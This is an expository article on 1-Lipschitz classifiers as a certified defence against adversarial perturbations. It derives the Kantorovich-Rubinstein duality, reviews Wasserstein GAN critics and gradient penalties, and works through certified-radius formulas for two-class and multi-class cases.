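# Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality and 1-Lipschitz classifiers as a certified defence against adversarial perturbations

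## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and Lipschitz functions

A 1-Lipschitz classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns inputs to classes using a score that never changes by more than the input does. A small change to an image therefore cannot alter the prediction if the score starts far enough from the threshold between classes. This makes such models a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses in order to change the model's answer. The defence is certified because a short calculation gives, for each input, a distance within which no change can alter the prediction. 1-Lipschitz functions also appear in the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, a result in optimal transport (the mathematics of moving mass from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible), and researchers have used that theorem to train such classifiers.

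### Classifiers, scores and distances

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers choose the label using a score function, which maps the input to one or more real numbers. With two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign determines the class, and the inputs whose score is zero form the decision boundary. With more classes, the score function returns one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the absolute value of the score in the two-class case, and the difference between the two highest scores otherwise.

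A program represents a picture as a list of numbers. Much of the work on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value, called a grey level here, is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, which is why distances in this literature are often written as fractions with denominator 255.

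A perturbation δ is a list of changes added to the input x, one for each value, and its size depends on the norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. Both are l-p norms, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) define in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 grey levels gives an l-infinity norm of 8/255, about 0.03, but an l2 norm √3072 times as large, about 1.74. If only one value changes, from 0 to 255, both norms equal 1. An adversarial perturbation is a δ that is small in the stated norm and for which x and x + δ receive different labels.

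### The first reports

The study of such perturbations began in computer security, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper posted as a preprint in 2017, treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and lowers its score as far as possible while staying within a fixed distance of the start. The attack uses gradient descent, because the gradient gives the direction in which a small step changes the score fastest. On handwritten digits, the method turned a "3" into an image that a linear classifier classified as a "7", although it hardly looked like one. A more practical test used malware in PDF files, where the classifier counted keywords and the attacker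 could only add them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector.

Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They also asked how much each layer of a network can amplify a disturbance. The product of these worst-case gains is an upper bound on the gain of the whole network, and *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits them with the first bound of this kind. Their bounds were large, which, as they pointed out, does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough bound would rule them out. Lipschitz defences are based on this idea, though it took years before anyone could build networks with small bounds that also classified well.

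Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause is how linear neural networks are, whereas early explanations had blamed overfitting and nonlinearity. A linear score has the form w·x + b, with one weight per input value. Changing every value by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The changes are small, but they add up because each one raises the score. If the 3,072 weights average 0.1 in absolute value, changing each input value by one grey level raises the score by about 1.2.

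### Empirical and certified robustness

An attack searches for an adversarial input, and its failure does not prove that none exists. For example, in the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the linear detector because their score was almost flat around many malicious files, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often against the same networks.

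This pattern recurred for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences without certificates from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker, which its improved attacks could get around. Even testing with a strong standard attack can greatly overestimate robustness. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the new attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) lowered the estimate of robust accuracy by over 22% compared with an established gradient-based attack. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) still give the same reason for wanting proofs, which is that a model that passes today's tests may fail against future attacks.

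A certificate proves that no perturbation within a certain distance of an input, called the certified radius, changes the prediction. To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers fix a radius ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attacks that were tried. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because attacks can miss adversarial perturbations and a certified radius can be smaller than the distance that is actually safe. For example, if the empirical figure is 700 out of 1,000 test images and the certified figure is 550, the true robust accuracy on those images is somewhere from 55% to 70%. Stronger attacks could lower the empirical figure, but not below 55%.

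A certificate guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, even if that prediction is wrong, as when the model mistakes a cat for a dog. CRA therefore counts an input only if its prediction is both certified and correct.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to deceive while offering no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, can be easy to certify but fragile. Its boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it runs along the weight vector w, and the exact distance from an input x is |w·x + b| divided by the l2 norm of w. Take two pixel values with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. At the input (0.6, 0.82) the score is 0.08 and the norm of w is 5, so the boundary is 0.016 away, about four grey levels. This certificate cannot be improved,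 because it equals the true distance, yet the classifier is fragile at this input. The linear malware detector was also easy to evade, even though its robustness could have been calculated exactly.

### How large the standard radii are

Papers usually report CRA on CIFAR-10 at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) chose the smallest in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* so that the l2 ball would have roughly the same volume as an l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. Their formula gives 36/255 if the dimension is the image's 1,024 pixels rather than its 3,072 colour values. With all the colour values, an l2 ball of equal volume would have a radius of about 54/255, so 36/255 is best treated as a convention.

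These are small distances. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, 0.141 amounts to about 0.65 of a grey level per value, and even 0.424 comes to less than two levels. Concentrated in one colour of one pixel, 0.141 allows a change of 36 levels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Hu and colleagues report CRA at a radius of 1, but a picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an even spread again gives roughly 0.66 of a level per value. Tests by attack tend to allow larger changes. For CIFAR-10, *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) uses 0.5 in the l2 norm, three and a half times the smallest certified radius, and 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

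A ball of radius 0.141 contains far too many images to check one by one. A perturbation that changes 1,296 of an image's values by one grey level each has an l2 norm of exactly 36/255, and the choice of which 1,296 to change already gives more than 10^900 different images. Exact verification programs avoid this enumeration by treating the network as a system of constraints, but Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so the known methods can become impractically slow as the network grows. A proof that takes little computation needs some property of the score function that holds throughout the ball.

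### The Lipschitz constant

The property in question is a limit on how fast a function can change. It bears the name of Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who wrote down an inequality of this type in 1864 while studying Fourier series. A real-valued function f is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of points x and y,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds, or in other words the largest ratio of output change to input change (strictly, the least upper bound of the ratios). A function with a constant of at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz.

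For f(x) = x on the number line, the ratio is always 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. For f(x) = x², the ratio is |x² − y²| / |x − y| = |x + y|, which grows without limit as both points move away from 0 in the same direction, so no constant works for the whole line. If x and y are restricted to the range from 0 to 1, where pixel values lie, |x + y| stays below 2 but can get arbitrarily close to it, so the constant is 2. The Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the domain as well as the function.

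The Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of norms. Let f add up all 3,072 values of an image. A perturbation with an l-infinity norm of ε can raise each value by ε and the sum by 3,072ε, so the constant is 3,072 for that norm. A perturbation with an l2 norm of ε raises the sum most when it is spread evenly across the values. The sum then rises by √3072 · ε, so the constant is about 55. To distinguish these cases, Luo and colleagues write the constant with both the input and output norms. The label "1-Lipschitz" means little without the norms, and in most work on certified classifiers the input norm is l2.

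When researchers call a classifier 1-Lipschitz, they mean that its score function is 1-Lipschitz. The label itself cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input if the classifier assigns more than one label on a connected space of inputs, because the label jumps at the boundary. For a two-class score, if the score at x is 0.3, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can bring the score to zero, so none can change the label.

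A large score does not by itself guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues mapped the surroundings of one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, the margin was 10.2 and fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 units of score per unit of distance. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin fell slowly enough to certify a radius of about 0.24 around the same image. The ordinary network also has a Lipschitz constant, as does nearly every feed-forward network built from standard layers (attention layers are the exception). But after ordinary training the constant's value is unknown, and multiplying the gains of the layers usually gives an estimate too high for a useful certificate. The practical task is to build networks whose constant is small and known, and to train them to have large margins despite that constraint.

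The reasoning so far does not involve probability distributions or the movement of mass. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem concerns the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. It states that this distance equals the largest difference in mean value that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between the two distributions. Brau and colleagues derive their certificates without the theorem and introduce it only near the end, among the uses of Lipschitz networks beyond robustness. But the theorem and the certificate both rely on 1-Lipschitz functions, which raises the question of what optimal transport adds to the fact that a slowly changing function is hard to fool.

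## The Wasserstein distance and its Kantorovich-Rubinstein dual

The Wasserstein distance, written W1, is traditionally pictured as the least total work needed to fill a hole with a pile of earth of the same volume. The work of moving each shovelful is its mass times the distance it travels. Computer scientists therefore also call W1 the earth mover's distance.

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, with the earthworks of fortresses in mind. Leonid Kantorovich defined the distance in 1939, in a Soviet study of production planning. The theorem that links it to 1-Lipschitz functions is named after Kantorovich and his student Gennadii Rubinstein, who published together on such problems in 1957. In 1970 Roland Dobrushin named the distance after Leonid Vaserstein, in whose work he had found it. Most authors writing in English use the German spelling, "Wasserstein".

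### Transport plans

In a problem with two classes, let P+ be the distribution of the inputs in the positive class and P− the distribution of those in the negative class. This is the notation of Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, who use W1 to train classifiers. A transport plan π, also called a coupling, is a joint distribution of pairs (x, z) in which x on its own follows P+ and z on its own follows P−. It specifies how much mass goes from each point x to each point z. Writing E for a mean and d for the distance between points,

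W1(P+, P−) = the smallest value of E_π[d(x, z)] over all transport plans π.

(Strictly, this is the greatest lower bound of the values.) Any metric can serve as d, as long as the 1-Lipschitz condition uses the same one.

For example, on the number line, let P+ have mass 0.1 at 1 and 0.9 at 10, and let P− have mass 0.5 at each of 0 and 2. Mass can take four routes, and once we choose the amount t that goes from 1 to 0, the totals at the four points determine the amounts on the other three.

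| Route | Distance | Mass in any plan | Mass in the cheapest plan | Cost in the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1 | t | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.1 − t | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 0 | 10 | 0.5 − t | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 to 2 | 8 | 0.4 + t | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The total cost is 8.3 − 2t. Since t cannot exceed 0.1, the minimum cost is 8.1, which is W1. Every other plan moves some mass from 1 to 2 and other mass from 10 to 0. Swapping their destinations lowers the cost by 2 per unit of mass swapped.

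### A lower bound from any 1-Lipschitz function

Searching through all plans is easy with four points and hopeless with a large collection of photographs. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem gives another way to reach the same number. Half of it takes one line. For any 1-Lipschitz function f and any plan π,

E_P+[f] − E_P−[f] = E_π[f(x) − f(z)] ≤ E_π[d(x, z)].

The equality holds because x follows P+ and z follows P−, and the inequality is the Lipschitz condition applied to each pair. So the difference between the two means of f cannot exceed the cost of any plan. In the example, f(x) = x has mean 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.1 under P+ and mean 1 under P−. The difference is 8.1, so no plan can cost less. The plan in the table costs exactly 8.1, so it is optimal.

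The other half of the theorem is that some 1-Lipschitz functions always come as close to the cost of the cheapest plan as one likes:

W1(P+, P−) = sup { E_P+[f] − E_P−[f] : f is 1-Lipschitz },

where sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound. The right-hand side is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) dual.

### Why the two sides are equal

Suppose first that both distributions consist of finitely many points, with mass a_i at x_i for P+ and mass b_j at z_j for P−. A plan is then a table of non-negative numbers π_ij in which row i adds up to a_i and column j adds up to b_j. Finding the cheapest plan means minimising the sum of π_ij · d(x_i, z_j). The cost and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, and every linear programme has a dual problem with one unknown for each constraint. Here the dual has a number u(x_i) for each row and a number v(z_j) for each column:

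maximise Σ a_i u(x_i) + Σ b_j v(z_j), subject to u(x_i) + v(z_j) ≤ d(x_i, z_j) for all i and j.

Luis Caffarelli interpreted this problem economically. A company ships coal from mines to factories, and a haulier offers to do it instead, charging u(x) per unit to load at mine x and v(z) per unit to unload at factory z. The company accepts only if u(x) + v(z) never exceeds its own cost of shipping a unit from x to z. The haulier therefore cannot earn more than the company's cheapest plan would cost. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the haulier earns exactly that amount by setting the best prices.

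So far there are two functions, u and v. To merge them, start with the best prices, keep v as it is and raise u as far as the constraints allow:

f(x) = the minimum over j of d(x, z_j) − v(z_j).

Replacing u by f cannot lower the total, because the masses a_i are positive. The formula also defines f at every point of the space, including points that carry no mass. On a graph, each z_j has an upward-opening cone of slope 1 above it, and f(x) is the height of the lowest cone at x.

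The function f is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. For any points x and y, d(x, z_j) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z_j). Subtracting v(z_j) from both sides and taking the minimum over j gives f(x) ≤ d(x, y) + f(y). Exchanging x and y gives f(y) ≤ d(x, y) + f(x), so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

We now eliminate v. At x = z_j, one of the terms in the minimum is d(z_j, z_j) − v(z_j) = −v(z_j), so f(z_j) ≤ −v(z_j), or equivalently v(z_j) ≤ −f(z_j). Replacing v by −f therefore cannot lower the total either. The new pair satisfies the constraints because f(x_i) − f(z_j) ≤ d(x_i, z_j) by the Lipschitz condition. The total is now Σ a_i f(x_i) − Σ b_j f(z_j), the difference between the two means of a single 1-Lipschitz function. It started at W1 and has not fallen, and by the one-line inequality it cannot exceed W1, so the two sides are equal.

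In the four-point example, the best prices include v(0) = 0 and v(2) = −2. The construction then gives f(x) = min(|x|, |x − 2| + 2) = |x|, which agrees with f(x) = x at all four points and so yields the same value, 8.1.

For general distributions, integrals replace the sums and the proof needs some measure theory, but the theorem holds whenever both distributions have a finite mean distance from some fixed point. Any distribution over images with pixel values between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition because the distances between such images are bounded.

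### Why the proof fails for squared distance

The linear programme and its dual with two functions work for almost any cost of moving mass. Reducing the two functions to one used the fact that d is a metric. The triangle inequality and symmetry made f 1-Lipschitz, and the zero distance from a point to itself removed v. This argument does not apply to squared distance, which violates the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

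The single-function formula gives the wrong answer for squared distance. The condition would be f(x) − f(z) ≤ |x − z|² for all points x and z on the line. If an interval of length L is split into n equal pieces, f can change by at most (L/n)² over each piece, and so by at most L²/n over the whole interval. This holds for every n, so f must be constant and the supremum is 0. But in the four-point example, the minimum transport cost under squared distance is 72.1. *Training Generative Networks with general Optimal Transport distances* (2019) accordingly treats the single-function formula as special to W1 and uses the general dual for other costs.

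### Potentials

A potential is a 1-Lipschitz function that attains the supremum in the KR dual. On a compact space, such as the set of all images of a given size, one always exists. Adding a constant to a potential gives another potential, because both means shift by the same amount. The dual therefore does not determine where the function crosses zero, so anyone classifying by its sign has to choose the constant separately.

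A potential f also falls by exactly the distance travelled, f(x) − f(z) = d(x, z), for almost every pair (x, z) that an optimal plan connects. This is because d(x, z) − (f(x) − f(z)) is never negative and has mean zero under the optimal plan, so it must be zero with probability 1.

For the Euclidean distance, this also fixes the slope between the two points, as Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) prove in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. Along the straight line from x to z, where x and z are a transported pair, f has to fall by the full length of the line. It cannot fall by more than the length of any part of the line over that part, so it must fall at a rate of exactly 1 all the way. If f is differentiable at a point on the line, its gradient there has a component of 1 in the direction from z to x. The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz function has norm at most 1, so it has no other component,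 and its norm is exactly 1.

The result requires x and z to be different points and the gradient to exist. The gradient can fail to exist at some points. For example, if the mass of P+ is spread evenly over a circle and P− is concentrated at the centre, the distance from the centre is a potential, but it has no gradient at the centre because its graph has a sharp tip there. Away from the lines along which mass travels, the result doesn't constrain the potential beyond the Lipschitz condition.

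In the four-point example, part of the mass goes from 10 to 0, so any potential must satisfy f(10) − f(0) = 10. Every potential therefore equals x plus a constant on the whole interval from 0 to 10. Potentials can differ outside the interval, and x, |x| and a function that stays flat below 0 are all examples. Because the values inside the interval are fixed up to a constant, every potential gives the point 2, which belongs to P−, a higher value than the point 1, which belongs to P+, and this matters when the function is used to classify.

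### Total variation

A more familiar way to compare two distributions is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It can also be written as a supremum over functions, which must take values between 0 and 1 but can be arbitrarily steep.

The four-point example has a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, because P+ and P− have no point in common. A function that equals 1 at points 1 and 10 and 0 at points 0 and 2 attains it. Moving the mass at 10 to 1,000 leaves the total variation distance at 1 but raises W1 from 8.1 to 899.1. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) make the same comparison in *Wasserstein GAN*, using two distributions spread evenly over parallel line segments a distance θ apart. W1 equals θ, so it shrinks smoothly to 0 as the segments approach each other, whereas the total variation distance stays at 1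 until they coincide and then drops to 0.

A function that is only required to be bounded can jump from 0 to 1 between two images that differ by a fraction of a grey level, so it may separate the classes perfectly and still give no protection against a small perturbation. A 1-Lipschitz function can have a large difference in means only if the classes are far apart in the chosen distance. The KR dual is a maximum over 1-Lipschitz functions, so every candidate has the property that a robustness certificate needs.

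### Estimating the supremum with a network

The KR dual became popular in machine learning through image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. If the distributions of generated and real images do not overlap, total variation and similar measures stay constant under small changes to the generator, so they give no direction for improving it. W1 does give one, but computing it as a minimum over all transport plans is intractable for images.

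Arjovsky and colleagues used the dual instead. In their Wasserstein GAN, the second network, which they call the critic, serves as f. Training the critic raises its average output on real images and lowers it on generated ones, so the difference between the averages approaches the supremum. Training the generator then reduces that difference. In their experiments, they trained the critic for five steps per generator step, with batches of 64 images.

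The critic must be Lipschitz, because otherwise it could increase the difference without limit by scaling up its output. The original method, from "Wasserstein GAN", enforced this by weight clipping, which cut each weight back to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every training step. A network with bounded weights is K-Lipschitz for some K that depends on its architecture and on the clipping range. The supremum over all K-Lipschitz functions is K times W1, so the critic estimates W1 up to an unknown factor, and only as well as a clipped network can approximate the best function. The factor does not change the direction of the generator's gradient, but it makes values from different critics hard to compare. The paper also acknowledged that, because a critic has limited capacity, it was unclear how close the estimate came to the true distance.

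Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". With a wide clipping range, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish in networks with many layers. Gulrajani and colleagues tested clipping on small artificial datasets, holding the generator fixed at the real data plus random noise and training the critic to convergence. The clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the structure of the data, and most of their weights ended up at the two ends of the permitted range. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping ranges tried.

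Their alternative was the gradient penalty, which relies on the slope of a potential. Since a potential has gradient norm 1 along the lines of transport, they added the following term to the quantity that the critic minimises:

λ · (‖∇f(y)‖ − 1)², averaged over random points y, with λ = 10.

Each y lies at a random position on the line between a real image and a generated one. Critics with the penalty trained stably in many architectures. Of 200 randomly chosen architectures, 147 reached a moderate standard of image quality only with the new method, 42 reached it with both the new method and an ordinary GAN, and none reached it only with the ordinary GAN.

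The proof only partly justifies the penalty, because it covers lines between points that an optimal plan connects, while the algorithm pairs real and generated images at random. More importantly for a defence, the penalty only discourages steepness at the sampled points, so the network can still have a slope greater than 1 there or elsewhere. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) makes the same distinction between penalties, which often train well but do not provably enforce the constraint, and architectures that do enforce it.

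### Underestimates and overestimates

If a network is 1-Lipschitz, the one-line inequality implies that its difference in means on two samples cannot exceed the W1 distance between them. Any error is therefore an underestimate, either because training stopped early or because no network of that design comes close to a Kantorovich potential. Of two such networks, the one with the larger difference on the same samples gives the better estimate.

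Anil and colleagues used this to measure how much different designs can express. They constructed pairs of distributions with a W1 of exactly 1 and cone-shaped potentials, in 128 to 512 dimensions. Constrained networks with ReLU, the common operation that sets negative values to zero between layers, reached only 0.46 to 0.60, while networks that instead sorted all the values in each layer reached 1.00. On real data, estimates of the distance between the MNIST handwritten digits and the output of one fixed generator ranged from 0.95 to 2.31 depending on the design. All of them estimate the same distance from below, so 0.95 is less than half the true value. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) shows that a network of the sorting type can in principle approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, although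 its bound on the network size needed grows extremely fast with the dimension.

A penalised network can overestimate or underestimate the distance. The four-point example shows how the estimate can be too high even with perfect training. Consider only critics of the form f(x) = s · x. Their difference in means is 8.1s and their slope is s everywhere, so the penalised objective is 8.1s − 10(s − 1)². This is largest at s = 1.405, where the difference in means is about 11.4 instead of 8.1. Between s = 1 and this value, increasing s adds more to the difference in means than to the penalty. A larger λ reduces the excess without removing it. Dividing by the critic's largest slope would correct the estimate, but in a deep network nobody knows that slope.

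### What samples can reveal about W1

Even the exact value of W1 between two samples can be far from the distance between the distributions they came from, because the samples are sparse. Calculating this value does not require a neural network. If each sample has n points, an optimal transport plan pairs the points one to one, and a standard algorithm finds the best pairing in time that grows as n³.

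Suppose n points are drawn from the uniform distribution on a cube in d dimensions. The balls of radius r around these points cover a volume of at most a constant times n r^d. If r is small enough that the balls cover no more than half of the cube, at least half of the mass has to travel farther than r to reach a sample point. The largest such r shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so W1 between the distribution and the sample cannot shrink faster than that. In *Approximation for Probability Distributions by Wasserstein GAN* (Gao, Ng and Zhou, 2021), the upper bound on the error from having only n real samples falls at the same rate, n^(−1/d), in three or more dimensions, and as n^(−1/2) in one dimension.

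A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with d = 3,072, halving n^(−1/d) would take more than 10^924 times as many samples. Real photographs are not spread evenly through the space of all possible images, and if they lie near a set of much lower dimension, the error may fall faster. The general bound does not determine how much faster, so this has to be measured.

Sampling also pushes the estimate upwards. For a fixed f, the difference in sample means is correct on average. But the W1 between samples uses the f that maximises this difference on those particular samples, so on average it is at least as large as the true W1. A truly 1-Lipschitz network's value on its training samples is therefore a lower bound on the W1 between those samples, but it may exceed the W1 between the distributions. Fresh samples remove this upward bias, because the network was not fitted to them. Gulrajani and colleagues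 saw this effect when they trained large critics on only 1,000 MNIST digits. They found that the values on training and held-out digits diverged, with both clipping and the penalty, and concluded that the critic no longer estimated W1 accurately.

Several researchers have since examined whether Wasserstein GANs compute W1. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared ways of enforcing the constraint. One of them computes the second function of the dual directly as a minimum, as in the proof above, and needs no separate Lipschitz constraint. It estimated W1 more accurately but did not produce the best generators. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) argued in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail* that the critic's value is not a meaningful approximation of W1 and that the method succeeds because of this failure. Korotin, Kolesov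 and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back!*, tested the common methods on high-dimensional distributions with known W1. None of the methods computed W1 faithfully, although many gave a reasonable approximation of the gradient that the generator needs.

The last result explains how a poor estimate of W1 can still train a good generator. A classifier's certificate, by contrast, does not depend on the value of W1. A 1-Lipschitz network has a valid bound on how fast its score changes even if it falls far short of the supremum, while a penalised critic that comes close to the true W1 may have no such bound.

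## From a classification margin to a certified radius

If a classifier's score cannot change faster than a known rate, its value at an input gives a minimum distance to the decision boundary. With two classes, this distance, the certified radius, is the absolute value of the score divided by that rate. With more classes, the same calculation applies to the gaps between the top score and the others, using the maximum rate at which each gap can change, and the smallest result is the certified radius.

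### Two classes

Let the score f be L-Lipschitz, and suppose that f(x) is positive. For any perturbation δ, the Lipschitz condition gives

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L · ‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < f(x)/L. If f(x) is negative, the same argument applies to −f. The sign of f therefore cannot change within a distance of

|f(x)| / L

from x, in whichever norm the Lipschitz condition uses. With L = 2 and a score of 0.3, for example, the certified radius is 0.15. At exactly that distance the score may be zero, so strictly the guarantee covers only shorter perturbations. Hu and colleagues state the certificate with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in place of L. A loose bound makes the radius smaller, but the certificate still holds.

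This proof does not use the KR dual or any other fact about distributions. It applies to any 1-Lipschitz network, whether trained with the dual, trained with another loss or given random weights. Serrurier and colleagues train their classifiers with a loss based on the dual, but their derivation of the certificate assumes only that the trained network is 1-Lipschitz.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the predicted class y keeps its place as long as its score stays above all the others. For each rival class i, the difference f_y − f_i works as a two-class score, so the two-class certificate applies to it. Let L_yi be the Lipschitz constant of this difference. The prediction cannot change within the smallest of the resulting radii,

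r(x) = the minimum over i ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / L_yi.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) derives this form for any l-p norm. The minimum can come from a class other than the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and the two differences, 0.7 and 1.8, have Lipschitz constants of 0.5 and 1.5. The second class cannot overtake the first within a distance of 1.4, and the third cannot do so within 1.2. The radius is therefore 1.2, set by the class with the lowest score.

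Often only a single bound for the whole network is available. Suppose that the vector of all scores is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, so that a perturbation δ moves it by at most ‖δ‖. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. Each then changes by ‖δ‖/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2 · ‖δ‖. This means that L_yi is at most √2, and

r(x) = margin / √2.

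Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this version and a sharper one for networks whose last layer is linear. If the layers before the last are together L-Lipschitz and w_i is the last layer's weight vector for class i, then L_yi is at most L · ‖w_y − w_i‖. The sharper version uses the fact that the difference between two classes' scores changes slowly when their weight vectors are similar.

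Under the weaker assumption that each score is 1-Lipschitz by itself, one score can fall by ‖δ‖ while another rises by ‖δ‖. The gap can then shrink by 2‖δ‖, so the radius is half the margin. This applies to the multi-class networks of Serrurier and colleagues, which normalise the weights of each output separately.

For scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the margin is 0.7. If the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is 0.7/√2 = 0.495, which exceeds all three standard CIFAR-10 radii (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). If only the individual scores are 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is 0.35, which exceeds only the first two.

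A network whose score vector is 1-Lipschitz is not necessarily more robust than one whose scores are each 1-Lipschitz, even though its margin is divided by √2 instead of 2. For a single input value x, the scores x/√2 and −x/√2 form a 1-Lipschitz vector. At x = 0.3 their margin is 0.424, so the radius is 0.424/√2, or 0.3. The scores x and −x are each 1-Lipschitz, and their margin at the same point is 0.6, so the radius is 0.6/2, also 0.3. The two classifiers make identical predictions, but the second has larger scores. Serrurier and colleagues argue against comparing the two divisors directly because requiring the whole vector to be 1-Lipschitz may force the individual scores to change more slowly, which leads to smaller margins.

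### The general l-p form

Suppose now that the score vector is L-Lipschitz when the l-p norm measures both the input and the scores. If one score falls by a and another rises by b, then a^p + b^p is at most (L‖δ‖)^p. Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, which makes the greatest possible loss of margin 2^(1−1/p) · L‖δ‖. The radius is therefore

r(x) = margin / (2^(1−1/p) · L).

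*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) contains a full proof. For the margin of 0.7 and L = 1, the formula gives the following radii. They are not comparable because they are distances in different norms.

| Assumption | Divisor | Radius for a margin of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector 1-Lipschitz in l1 | 1 | 0.7 in l1 |
| Whole vector 1-Lipschitz in l2 | √2 | 0.495 in l2 |
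| Whole vector 1-Lipschitz in l-infinity | 2 | 0.35 in l-infinity |
| Each score 1-Lipschitz by itself, in any norm | 2 | 0.35 in that norm |

If changes in the score vector are measured in the l-infinity norm, assuming that the vector is 1-Lipschitz is the same as assuming that each score is, because the size of a change in the vector is the largest change in any one score. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example showing that the divisor 2 cannot be improved. The inputs are lists of zeros and ones, so any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in the l-infinity norm. The score of each class is minus the distance to the nearest example of that class. Each score is 1-Lipschitz and the margin at every example is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2. No classifier that gets all the examples right can have a larger certified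 radius at every example, because the point halfway between two examples with different labels is 1/2 from both.

The factor is easy to get wrong. For Lipschitz constant K, Anil and colleagues give the condition for l-infinity robustness at radius ε as a margin above Kε/2, but the correct condition is a margin above 2Kε. Suppose two classes have scores x and −x, so that K = 1. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.6, and the printed condition would certify every radius below 1.2. But moving the input to −0.1, a distance of 0.4, changes the prediction.

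### How close the certificate comes to the boundary

A certified radius is a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary, and a good certificate should be close to that distance. The signed distance function d gives this distance exactly. Its absolute value |d(x)| is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier puts in the other class, so no valid radius at x can be larger. The sign of d(x) is positive if the classifier puts x in the positive class and negative if it puts x in the negative class.

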